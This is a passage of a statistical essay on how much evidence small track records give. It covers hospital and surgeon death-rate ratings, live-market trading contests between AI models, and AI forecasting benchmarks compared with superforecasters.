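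Outside heart surgery, the evidence is weaker. *Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2006) covers 448,775 Medicare patients and 11 operations, including cancer surgery and the repair of blood vessels. Even after a correction for chance, each operation's death rate correlated at only 0.12 to 0.35 with the rate for the other operations combined. By the c² rule, unlimited data on the other operations would explain between 1% and 12% of the variation in an operation's death rate.

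Yet the same study found large differences when it divided hospitals into five groups by their results in other operations. In the worst group, 15.2% of patients died after pancreatic surgery, compared with 6.3% in the best. If the correlation for pancreatic surgery was 0.31, a gap that wide would require hospitals' true death rates to have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around an average of 10%, which is hard to believe. The 0.31 figure may be too low. The grouping also gave more weight to results from large hospitals, so part of the gap may reflect the advantage of size.

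All these correlations compare hospitals. Two kinds of operation at the same hospital may share nurses, an intensive care unit and often the surgeon, so a hospital's quality could carry over from one kind to the other even if an individual surgeon's skill didn't. Similarly, an advisor whose good results all came from working with one capable ministry may owe them partly to the ministry.

### Predicting later deaths

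Patients choosing a hospital need to know how well it will do in the future, so the best test of a rating is whether it predicts later deaths. The simplest improvement on raw rates is reliability adjustment, the same shrinkage that economists used for national leaders. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer tested it with Medicare data on three operations in *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality* (2010).

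This adjustment changes the ranking of hospitals only because it moves small hospitals further towards the average than large ones. Of the 428 hospitals with the best raw results for pancreatic surgery in 2003 and 2004, 403 had no deaths, often because they had done very few operations. The adjustment moved all but 16 of these to the middle of the ranking. Over the next two years, 7.6% of patients died at the hospitals that had ranked best on raw results, compared with 2.7% at those that had ranked best after adjustment.

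The adjustment did not help identify the worst hospitals. Few small hospitals had lost nearly all their patients, so the bottom of the ranking hardly changed. For coronary bypass, which most hospitals do often, adjustment made little difference at either end of the ranking.

Composite measures combine a hospital's deaths from a given operation with its deaths from related operations, the number of operations it does and sometimes other features. Each component gets more weight if it is reliable and closely related to the result of interest. *Composite Measures for Rating Hospital Quality with Major Surgery* (Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, 2012) compared several ratings from 2005 and 2006 by how well they predicted deaths in 2007 and 2008.

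| Operation | Raw death rate | After reliability adjustment | Number of operations | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary bypass | 27% | 38% | 14% | 54% |
| Aortic valve replacement | 12% | 21% | 18% | 47% |
| Opening arteries with a catheter | 15% | 35% | 16% | 45% |
| Pancreatic cancer surgery | 7% | 41% | 59% | 98% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 8% | 50% | 60% | 92% |

*Share of the later variation between hospitals that each rating explained, leaving out the estimated effect of chance.*

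The 98% and 92% are probably too high, because it is hard to estimate how much hospitals differ when most of them rarely do the operation. But the composite did best for all five operations. Much of its advantage in cancer surgery came from the number of operations a hospital did, which isn't a record of success. For oesophageal surgery, the composite also gave twice as much weight to deaths after colon surgery as to deaths after oesophageal surgery itself (29% against 14%). An earlier paper, *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital* (Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, 2009), found that even a simple combination of caseload and death rate predicted later results better than either alone.

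Adding more measures doesn't always improve a prediction. When Staiger and colleagues predicted later deaths from aortic valve replacement, the operation's own death rate explained 32% of the variation between hospitals. Adding the number of valve operations raised this only to 34%, but adding results and caseloads from other heart surgery raised it to 70%. Adding operations outside heart surgery then lowered it to 66%, and the version with every available measure explained 62%. Each added measure needs a weight, which has to be estimated, and a weak predictor can add more error than information. This gives leaders a reason to be wary of a score that combines everything known about an advisor.

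### Years, teams and more frequent outcomes

Researchers can also enlarge a surgeon's record by adding older results, colleagues' results, or outcomes more common than death. The c²R rule applies in each case, where c is the correlation between the skill the larger record measures and the skill that matters now.

Healio (2013) reported that Walker and colleagues suggested using three or five years of data for surgeons with few cases, but warned that a surgeon's skill and practice may change in that time. If surgeons' current skill correlates at 0.7 with their skill five years ago, results from that year can't explain more than 49% of the variation in their current skill. Results from an earlier version of an AI model are limited in the same way.

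Walker's group and Harrison's group both recommended reporting results by hospital when individual surgeons have too few cases. MacFie, presenting the position of the British and Irish surgical associations, also expected more emphasis on units and called individual surgeons' death rates alone "insufficient and possibly misleading". Whether pooling a team's results helps depends on the source of the problem.

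Pooling a surgical team's results makes it easier to detect a problem that affects the whole team, but harder to find one bad surgeon on a good team. Suppose the average death rate is 4% and a team of five surgeons shares its cases equally. If poor intensive care doubles the rate for all five, detecting the problem with 80% power takes about 190 operations, or 38 per surgeon. But if four surgeons are average and the fifth has a death rate of 12%, the team's rate is only 5.6%. Detecting that increase takes about 1,040 operations, or 208 per surgeon, while the fifth surgeon's own record would be enough after about 56 operations.

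More frequent outcomes, such as complications, can make a record more reliable without making it more useful. In the aortic valve data, complications had a reliability of 0.62, nearly twice that of deaths, but a correlation of only 0.32 with the true death rate. Even unlimited data on complications would explain only about 10% of the variation in deaths. Staiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Insurance records may list complications inaccurately, and hospitals may differ less in how often complications occur than in how often they save the patients who have them.

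Checking whether hospitals follow recommended procedures worked even less well. In the 2012 comparison, the government's published scores for steps such as preventing infections explained only 2% to 5% of the later variation in deaths. Frequent outcomes are still worth measuring when they matter to patients in themselves, and some combinations of measures seem promising. *Composite quality measures of abdominal surgery at a population level* describes a score based on deaths, transfers to other hospitals and length of stay that distinguished between hospitals better than a single measure did, even when the hospitals had few cases. But a score that reliably distinguishes between hospitals may still measure something other than the risk of death.

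### When pooling hides a bad surgeon

Shrinkage gives the smallest typical error across all surgeons, but it can be badly wrong about the few who matter most. Suppose 99% of surgeons have a true death rate of 3% and 1% have a rate of 15%. A surgeon with eight deaths in 55 operations has a raw rate of 14.5%. The standard formula gives this record a reliability of 0.21 and shrinks the estimated death rate to 5.5%, which looks only moderately bad.

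Bayes' rule gives a very different answer, an expected death rate of 13.7%. The surgeon's record is about 790 times as probable at a 15% death rate as at 3%, which raises the probability that this is one of the dangerous surgeons from 1% to 89%. The standard formula fails here because it is designed for skill that follows a roughly normal curve, and these surgeons fall into two separate groups.

A hospital could use adjusted scores to help patients choose among surgeons and a separate test to look for dangerous ones. The test should have a lower threshold for reviewing a surgeon's cases than for suspending the surgeon. Harrison and colleagues also recommend monitoring results continuously, so that a hospital notices a run of deaths before the next annual report. Checking more often produces more false alarms, but reviewing a good surgeon's cases does much less harm than letting a dangerous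 one keep operating.

Pooling also requires choosing which group's average to shrink towards. Shrinking a small hospital's death rate towards the overall average may make the hospital look safer than it is. *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (2003) studied 474,108 patients and found that, for all eight operations it covered, death rates were higher among patients whose surgeons did the operation less often. Dimick and colleagues therefore prefer to shrink a hospital's rate towards the average for hospitals with a similar caseload.

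When there is little data, the estimated death rate depends largely on the choice of comparison group. Suppose a hospital has had no deaths in a few pancreas operations, and its record has a reliability of 0.15. Suppose also that the average death rate is 8% for all hospitals and 14% for small ones. The hospital's estimated rate is then 6.8% if compared with all hospitals and 11.9% if compared with small ones. Comparing it with small hospitals probably gives the better prediction, but also counts other hospitals' deaths against one that may be excellent.

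A leader must likewise choose whether to compare a former general with other generals, with other advisors or with everyone who has advised on that region. Pooling an advisor's own results from different fields also requires a value for c. Researchers could estimate c for surgery because hundreds of hospitals did several of the same operations. No comparable data exist for people who have advised on both wars and trade talks, so the leader has to guess c. An advisor's record on trade can explain at most 9% of the variation in skill on war if c is 0.3, and at most 49% if c is 0.7.

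## AI models trading real money

A researcher can give the same problem to the same AI model a hundred times, which should make AI advisors easier to judge than human ones. Several public contests have had AI models trade in live markets. These contests show the limits of repetition, because researchers can rerun a model but not the market it traded in.

### Seventeen days of cryptocurrency

The American start-up Nof1 began the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, on 18 October 2025. The company gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies without human help. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling with borrowed money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every model received the same instructions and the same kinds of price data every two or three minutes, but no news.

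The contest ended on 3 November. Published accounts agree on the two models that made money but not on the four that lost it. The first column below uses the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*, and the second comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025).

| Model | Final balance (Protos) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
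|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The first column is probably right. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* cites the organisers as saying that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, whereas the balance ForkLog reports would mean a loss of only 59%.

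On 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at its peak but finished only $489 ahead. Grok 4 was up nearly 40% early on, according to Bruce, writing for the news site ChainCatcher, but finished down 45%.

Nof1 published the details of one trade, which show how few bets can produce such swings. Forty hours into the contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought $67,000 worth of Bitcoin with an account worth about $10,300. Over the next 16 hours it reviewed the position 443 times and chose to hold each time. Bitcoin rose less than 3%, but the account was then up 23%, mostly because of this trade. That is slightly more than Qwen's winning return two weeks later, but Claude went on to lose 31%. The 443 reviews add almost no evidence of skill, because they all concerned the same bet.

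Win rates don't tell the models apart either. Protos reports that all six made money on between 25% and 30% of their trades. Claude made only 38 trades, so its win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### How often random traders do as well

Magnus Ross's *Zero alpha* (2025) compared the models' mid-contest gains with those of simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, about as often and with similar leverage. A result as good as the best model's occurred in about 10% of simulations.

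If that figure is for one random trader, it understates the role of luck, because the contest had six entrants and people naturally looked at the leader. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does as well is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

Two models had doubled their money. If six random traders were independent, the chance that at least two would do as well as the best model would be only 11%. But traders who hold the same few coins are not independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 and follow a normal curve, the chance of at least one such success falls to about 32%, while the chance of at least two rises to about 15%. A second success in the same rising market therefore adds only weak evidence of skill.

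Ross began writing when the gains looked impressive, so a fair test compares the leader with random traders at their own best moments. A simple random walk is about twice as likely to reach a high level at some point as to end above it. If that held here, about 20% of random traders would match the leader's gain at some point, and at least one in a group of six would do so about 74% of the time.

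When the contest ended, Ross compared the final results with the simulations and found that no model did better than random. Nof1 itself had warned that early successes "may be the result of luck" and that one short season has limited statistical power. Under the formula used earlier for fund managers, a 17-day test has 80% power only if the trader's yearly information ratio is about 13 or higher, compared with 0.5 for a good fund manager.

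### Thirty-two results from one fortnight

In Nof1's next round, in November and December 2025, eight models bet on US technology shares in four contests with different rules. One set of rules made the models trade defensively, another let them see their rivals' results, and a third allowed high leverage. Each model had $10,000 per contest. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by ThinkAdvisor, the models made a profit in only six of the 32 results and lost about a third of the money overall. They traded synthetic tokens that followed the shares, not the shares themselves, according to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 新浪网.

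All 32 results came from the same two weeks and the same handful of companies, and each model appears four times, so the results are likely to be correlated. An average correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to about eight, and 0.3 would reduce it to about three. If each result were an independent coin toss, six or fewer profits in 32 would happen about once in 3,700 tries, but that figure overstates the evidence that the models are worse than chance.

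The six profits also overlap, because four of them belong to Grok 4.20, which made money in all four contests, according to Aigazine. It gained 34.6% in the contest where it could see its rivals' results and less than 4% in each of the others. A model that happened to favour the right shares that fortnight could have produced the same record, so four profits under four sets of rules don't prove that Grok can cope with any rules.

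Trading costs explain the general losses better than bad luck does. Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades when it made its largest gain, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same instructions. In early trials for the first season, Nof1 had found that fees wiped out the models' many small gains. Costs build up with every trade, so you can tell from a short record that a model trades too much long before you can tell whether it picks well.

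### Rankings that didn't last

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for longer, from 12 January to 9 March 2026, on markets where people bet on events. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Each model had $10,000 on the exchange Kalshi and could choose from a fixed list of markets. From 9 February, the models also bet real money on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves.

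All six AI models lost heavily on Kalshi, by 24% on average. On Polymarket they lost 1.1% on average, and the model with the best result there placed no bets.

| Model | Kalshi, 12 January to 14 February | Kalshi, 15 February to 9 March | Polymarket, 9 February to 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −1.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −2.7% |
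| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | 0.0% (no bets) |

*Results from Zhang and colleagues. The middle column is calculated from the balances at the start and end of that period.*

Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread in returns to systematic differences in accuracy and discipline, not to luck, but they report no significance tests. If those differences were lasting, the models that did best in the first period should have tended to do best in the second. Instead the order nearly reversed, and the two worst models became the two best. With only six models, luck would produce a rank correlation this far from zero about one time in ten. Models that had already lost a quarter of their money may also have started betting less. So the reversal isn't good evidence that early winners get worse, but there is no sign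 in the table that skill persisted.

The number of bets also exaggerates how much evidence there is. The models had 700 settled positions on Kalshi in total, but 71% to 97% of each model's positions were on the weather, mostly in a few American cities. One wrong temperature forecast can lose several bets at once. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in about five hours when several related bets went against it, and it ended the contest down 20%.

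Win rates can mislead because they don't account for the price of each bet. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled bets but lost money, while GLM-4.7 won about 11% and nearly broke even. Someone who pays 90 cents for each contract has to win more than 90% of the time to make a profit.

### Newer models

In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school began testing ten AI models, each with $100,000 to trade currencies, precious metals and a share index at live prices. After six weeks, the results ranged from a 9.9% gain by Qwen to a 15.1% loss by DeepSeek (HKU Business School, *Testing AI in the Real World*, 2026).

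The best and worst of ten equally skilled traders will usually finish about three standard deviations apart. Luck would therefore explain the whole 25-point gap if six-week returns had a standard deviation of about 8 points, equivalent to a yearly volatility of 24%. A trader could reach that volatility by using about three times leverage on a currency pair with a yearly volatility of 8%.

Versions of Qwen came first both here and in the first Alpha Arena, though they were different models. If all ten models were equally good, the earlier winner would still have a one in ten chance of winning again, so the second win is slight evidence of skill at most. DeepSeek fell from second place to last. The business school describes its results as a snapshot of one set of market conditions.

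All of these models are now out of date, and according to 新浪网, Nof1 had not started its second full season by late November 2026. The newest models have, however, run small businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the research group Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203, mainly because of its advertising.

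That ranking mostly measures how cautious the models were. In three days, a business can pay for advertising but can't earn customers' trust, so a longer test could easily rank the models differently.

Public contests may also miss the best AI traders. ThinkAdvisor quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, who expects that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while." A fund with a profitable strategy has good reason to hide it. The selection effect is the opposite for human fund managers, whose successes get the publicity.

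### Repeating the model but not the market

A contest result has at least three parts:

result = skill + market luck + run luck

Run luck arises because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions can lead to different trades. Market luck is how well the model's habits happen to suit the period. For example, Nof1 found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever bet on falling prices, so every copy of it would tend to do well in a boom and badly in a crash.

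Suppose a researcher tests a model in m separate periods and runs it k times in each. If market luck has variance σ_M² and run luck has variance σ_R², the noise in the average has variance

σ_M²/m + σ_R²/(mk)

More runs reduce only run luck. The table below assumes that the standard deviation over a fortnight is 20 percentage points for market luck and 15 for run luck, and that fortnights are independent.

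| Test | Noise in the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 run in one fortnight | 25.0 |
| 100 runs in one fortnight | 20.1 |
| 10 runs in each of 10 fortnights | 6.5 |
| 1 run in each of 100 fortnights | 2.5 |

One hundred runs in a single fortnight are barely more informative than one, and they can be more misleading. If the standard deviation between runs is 15 points, a researcher who looks only at that variation will calculate a standard error of 15/√100, or 1.5 points. If the market happened to suit the model and the runs gained 20 points on average, the result would look more than 13 standard errors from zero, even though market luck has a standard deviation of 20 points.

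Repeated runs are still useful. If a model finishes first in one run and last in another, the ranking from a single run means little, and Nof1 did see rankings change between its trials. Repetition also reveals habits that can't be seen from profits alone. In those trials, Qwen consistently took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, although its confidence seemed unrelated to how well it traded.

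Researchers can also vary the instructions. Nof1 found that the models were highly sensitive to apparently trivial changes in wording. Several misread price data listed from newest to oldest, even when notes explained the order. A model's record therefore depends partly on its instructions and the software around it. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), Qian, Peng and colleagues addressed this by combining five models with four trading-agent designs, so that each model has a record under several designs.

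A simulation avoids the limits of a single market because researchers can generate a new market for every run. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes CEO-Bench, a Princeton University test in which models run an imaginary start-up for 500 days with $1 million. Claude Fable 5 finished the better of its two runs with $47 million. Two runs are few, but researchers could do hundreds and learn how well the model runs the simulated company. Even unlimited runs would reveal only part of its skill at running a real one, just as a surgeon's results in one operation reveal only part of their skill at another.

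### Better tests

A contest should include some entrants with no skill. The simplest keeps its money in cash, which would have beaten four of the six models in the first Alpha Arena, 26 of the 32 results in the US share contests and every model on Kalshi. A buy-and-hold portfolio shows how much of a gain came from a rising market, and 新浪网 reports that Nof1 plans to add one. Random traders like Ross's show how much results vary by luck alone. These traders should pay the same fees and use the same leverage as the models, and the organisers should compare the best model with the best of an equal number of random traders.

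Starting the test on many different dates also helps. If Alpha Arena had ended on 27 October, two models would have finished with twice their money, so relying on a single start and end date can change what people conclude. But overlapping contests share the same market luck, as overlapping private equity funds do. If organisers started a 17-day contest every day for a year, they would have about 350 results, but at most 21 would come from contests that didn't overlap.

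Testing a model on past markets would be much quicker than waiting for new results, but its training data may include what happened. As ThinkAdvisor points out, current models' training data already covers the share price moves of March 2020, so they could profit from a replay of that month without any skill. Researchers can avoid this by using only market data from after the model's training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. They must also stop the model from finding later news through web search, and settle its instructions before seeing which ones would have made money.

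The newest model then always has the least usable history. If a model's training data ended eight months ago, it can be tested on at most eight months of replayed markets, or about 17 separate fortnights. At the noise levels in the table above, one run per fortnight gives a standard error of about 6 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 4.9. The usable history grows every month, but by the time it covers several years, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

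## AI models forecasting events and ranking new companies

Trading contests are noisy partly because every entrant's trades depend on the same few weeks in the same market. Forecasting questions can cover many more separate events, such as an election, a drought and a merger. An AI model can estimate the chances of thousands of such events in a day, which would take a human advisor years.

This solves only part of the small-number problem, because a model can make forecasts for 2036 today, but nobody can score them until 2036. The large records so far come mostly from questions that resolve within weeks or months.

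### AI models and superforecasters

ForecastBench tests AI models on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. As Epoch AI explains, it takes "market" questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Each round has 250 questions of each kind. The scores are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty and converted to a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

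According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters were ahead of the best model by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several had probably done so already. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models with automated news searches. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

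The tests therefore found no clear difference, but a small record can easily hide one, as it does for surgeons. The human record here is small and old. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the ForecastBench data, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, yet each kind counts for half of the overall score. The latest models answered none of the same questions, so luck that would have affected both groups doesn't cancel out of the comparison.

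On market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by comparing each forecast with the market price. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's was 0.022 better, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The two margins differ by about 0.005, with noise of about 0.012. More forecasts from Cassi would reduce only part of that noise. Even if Cassi's score had no noise, detecting a gap this small with 80% power would take about 1,200 resolved market questions from the superforecasters.

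Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing the newest AI systems with "a frozen human baseline from a single 2024 engagement". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Early leads on the leaderboard can also disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) describes four Google DeepMind models that were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one was still ahead. When many systems enter, some of the ones people notice for being first to pass the human score will have been lucky.

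### Bots against professionals

Metaculus makes a fairer comparison by having bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. It combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six seasons.

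| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The 95% interval for the bot team's score was −28.6 to −11.4 in the second quarter of 2025 (93 questions) and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026 (99 questions).

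Telling who is ahead now is much harder. The spring interval implies that luck moves the score on a single question by about 18 points. If the professionals' true lead equaled that season's 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,300 shared questions. The summer lead was 0.26 points, and its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Detecting a true lead that small would take roughly 900 times as many questions as the summer season had.

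The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete with the general public, a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026 and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots. First place in a large tournament is weak evidence of any one bot's skill, but five places in the top ten would be surprising if the bots were much worse than the best people.

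Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that researchers should test how well they do on other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a rival is to withdraw if the government imposes sanctions. Advisors often face such questions, but this forecast can be scored only if the government imposes sanctions. If the conditions are met a quarter of the time, researchers would need to ask 1,400 questions to get 350 that resolve.

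### How many questions it takes to beat the market

A model can score well on market questions just by repeating the market price, so a better test of its skill is whether it improves on the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated how many questions this takes. They define a model's edge as the market's average Brier score minus the model's. The luck in this edge follows the formula given earlier for two human forecasters, with the market as one of them. If the event has probability q, the market price is b and the model's forecast is p, the number of independent questions needed for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test is

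n = (2.487 / edge)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that events have a 50% chance and that the model typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. Detecting an edge of 0.02 then takes about 350 resolved questions.

The simulation also included models with much smaller differences from the market, of 0.003 to 0.008, which would take between 2,200 and 15,500 questions to detect. Each model answered about 350 questions. Three came out ahead of the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

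The simulated models are named after real ones, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but their scores don't measure the real models' performance. Although the paper's introduction calls its results live, the results section makes clear that they are simulated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also run the Foresight Arena platform, so they have an interest in showing that forecasters need long records on it, though their formula is correct.

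The assumption of a 15-point disagreement matters a lot when the edge is small. If a model's forecasts equal the true probabilities, its expected edge is the square of its disagreement with the market, (b − p)², which is 0.0225 for a 15-point disagreement. If a model gains only 0.003 from disagreements that large, most of them are noise. A model with accurate forecasts could get the same edge from disagreements of about 5 points, and its record would be much less noisy.

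| Edge over the market | Questions needed if the model disagrees by 15 points | Questions needed if the model's probabilities are exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 310 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 | 620 |
| 0.008 | 2,200 | 770 |
| 0.005 | 5,600 | 1,240 |
| 0.003 | 15,500 | 2,060 |

*Approximate numbers for 80% power when every event has a 50% chance. The middle column uses the assumptions of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov.*

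Foresight Arena has about seven questions in a round, and its creators think 200 rounds a year is realistic. At that rate, 350 questions would take three months and 15,500 would take 11 years.

Real results suggest that few models have any edge over the market. Dominus tested 527 entries on ForecastBench, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better. Without the correction, the superforecasters and Cassi were both significantly better. But about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if all of them were exactly as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by luck.

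Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi can fairly be tested without the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, than for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it topped the table, and Dominus's test a few weeks later probably used mostly the same results.

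ForecastBench usually gives its models the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Copying that price would score 70.9 on market questions, and three quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. A leader who knew only that a model scored 68 might think it was a good forecaster, even though most of its score above 50 came from the price.

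### Ranking 30 new companies

Strategic advice usually involves comparing options, not just predicting separate events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a test closer to this, a tournament in which about 20 AI models and several hundred people ranked new ventures before the results were known.

The ventures were 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps to fund new products. All had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Csaszar and colleagues used GPT-5 to write a 500-word summary of each one, leaving out its name and how much it had raised so far. Each model read two summaries at a time and chose the venture it predicted would raise more. It compared every pair in both orders, making 870 choices, and the researchers ranked the ventures by their number of wins. They stored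 all the predictions in a public archive before the fundraising ended.

Together, 346 managers judged the same 870 comparisons, three pairs each. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 ventures, on camera and without technology.

Csaszar and colleagues compared each ranking with the final order by money raised, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.74. The best investor got 0.45 and the worst 0.04, while the managers' combined ranking got 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor. (The paper's introduction puts the investor's figure at about 60%, which fits a correlation of 0.45 less well.)

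With 30 ventures, a random ranking has about a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.31. A forecaster with a true correlation of 0.45 would score above that about 80% of the time, so one cohort is large enough to detect fairly strong skill. The best of 20 random rankings would average only about 0.35, so Gemini's score can't plausibly be luck, even though it was picked as the best of 20 models.

One cohort is much less useful for comparing good forecasters. The 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.87 for Gemini's correlation and 0.1 to 0.7 for the best investor's. A direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Telling Gemini from GPT-5 Mini, whose correlation was 0.71, would take about 3,300 ventures if the luck in their scores were independent. Fewer are needed when both models rank the same ventures, but even a quarter of that number would be more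 than 800. Making 870 choices doesn't help, because they all depend on the same 30 results.

Whether a ranking is good also depends on what the leader wants from it. The ventures raised between $10 and $481,926, and the most successful one alone accounted for 36% of all the money, so finding the few big winners matters more than ordering the rest. The five ventures that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices, even though the managers' overall ranking was much worse. Finding or missing one or two ventures could account for most of the gap between 85% and 50%.

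The researchers repeated the test with a second cohort of 26 ventures, using only AI models. The correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best. Across the 19 models that took part both times, performance in the two cohorts correlated at about 0.54. If luck in the two cohorts was independent, about half the variation between models in one cohort reflected lasting differences. Results from a single cohort are therefore fairly good for choosing a group of models but poor for identifying the best one.

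More ventures would not fix every limitation. All 30 were technology projects on Kickstarter at the same time, so a model could do well by predicting what that season's backers would fund. Fundraising totals are also known within weeks and don't show whether a company survives. Csaszar and colleagues point out that their test leaves out competitors' reactions and how well a firm carries out its plans. In war or diplomacy, the other side's reaction may be the hardest part to predict.

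### Many questions about one event

As in human tournaments, questions that depend on the same event provide less evidence than independent ones. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's calculation assumes independent questions, and they acknowledge that including several markets on one election would violate this assumption.

Suppose the seven questions in each round all concern one event, and the luck in any two of them has a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8 times what it would be with independent questions. A record of 350 questions gives as much information as 125 independent ones, and detecting an edge of 0.02 would take about 980 questions.

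Automatically generated questions can have the same problem. On ForecastBench, a model can make up to eight forecasts for each dataset question, so 250 questions can produce 2,000 results. If luck has a correlation of 0.5 between any two of a question's eight forecasts, those 2,000 results provide about as much evidence as 440 independent ones. Shocks that affect several questions, such as a rise in oil prices, would reduce the number further.

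An organiser can reduce the problem by limiting the number of questions about any one event. When calculating margins of error, statisticians can also treat all the questions about an event as one group.

### Answers that leak into the test

Tests on past events have the same weakness as tests on past markets, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. Leaked outcomes make the model look more accurate than it is, and a larger test with the same leak makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

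Keeping later news out of a test is difficult. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave models news articles about past questions and set the search engine to return only articles published before each question was written. The search still returned some later articles, including ones that effectively revealed the answer. The researchers removed the ones they found.

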